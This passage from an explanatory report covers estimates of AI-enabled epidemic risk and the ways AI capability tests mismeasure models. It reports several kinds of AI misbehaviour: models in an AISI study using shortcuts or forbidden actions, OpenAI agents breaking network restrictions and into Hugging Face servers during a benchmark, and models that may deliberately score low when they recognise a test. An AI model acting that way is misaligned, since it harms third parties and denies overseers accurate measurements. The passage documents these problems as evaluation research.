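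The specialists in the study also estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if a model reached that level on the test. Mandatory screening of DNA orders and strong safeguards on AI models lowered the second estimate to 0.4%. By those medians, these measures would remove about 1.1 of the 1.2 percentage points that AI adds.

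These are judgements about events with almost no track record, so nobody can check them the way they can check a test score. The estimate for safeguards also assumes that developers keep control of their models, which they can't do once the weights are public. The specialists may have been less wrong about the danger than about the test, because a model could pass a written test years before it crosses the threshold of being useful to an attacker in a laboratory.

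### Where the measurements go wrong

Testers often fail to get the best out of a model, which is called weak elicitation. In an extreme case, o3 scored 35% or 90% on patching, depending on the software around it. AISI has found that raising the compute limit changes both a model's measured ability and how fast the best models seem to improve. Safety filters also affect scores. CWE-bench counts a refusal as a failure, so a model that declines security work looks worse at defence than it would be for a vetted defender with the filter off. Thresholds that depend on such scores seem to be crossed later than they really are.

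Saturated tests hide progress. According to Anthropic, no public exploitation benchmark was hard enough to measure Mythos Preview when the company announced it. ExploitGym and ExploitBench came out within weeks, and by September GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score on one of them. A forecaster who fits a trend to a saturated test will see an apparent slowdown because the test has no harder questions left.

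Models can also score too high by cheating. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models in an AISI study used shortcuts or forbidden actions to get answers in cyber tests. Heldt and colleagues recall that in July 2026, OpenAI agents with reduced safeguards used previously unknown flaws to get past network restrictions and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while looking for solutions to a benchmark. A score obtained that way would not measure ability at the benchmark's tasks, but the break-in was strong evidence of hacking ability.

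A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on cases where the model reasons about how OpenAI will grade it. Such a model might avoid an attack in the test that it would carry out elsewhere, or deliberately score low if a high score would lead to restrictions. OpenAI warns that the absence of failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

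Finally, a company can have an ability well before it publicly releases the model. Anthropic and its first partners, for example, were using Mythos Preview before it was announced. A model can also improve under the same name. An earlier version of Mythos Preview could not finish "Cooling Tower", but a later one finished it in three of ten attempts. Public scores may therefore date the first crossing of an attack threshold months too late, which matters most if somebody steals a model before its release.
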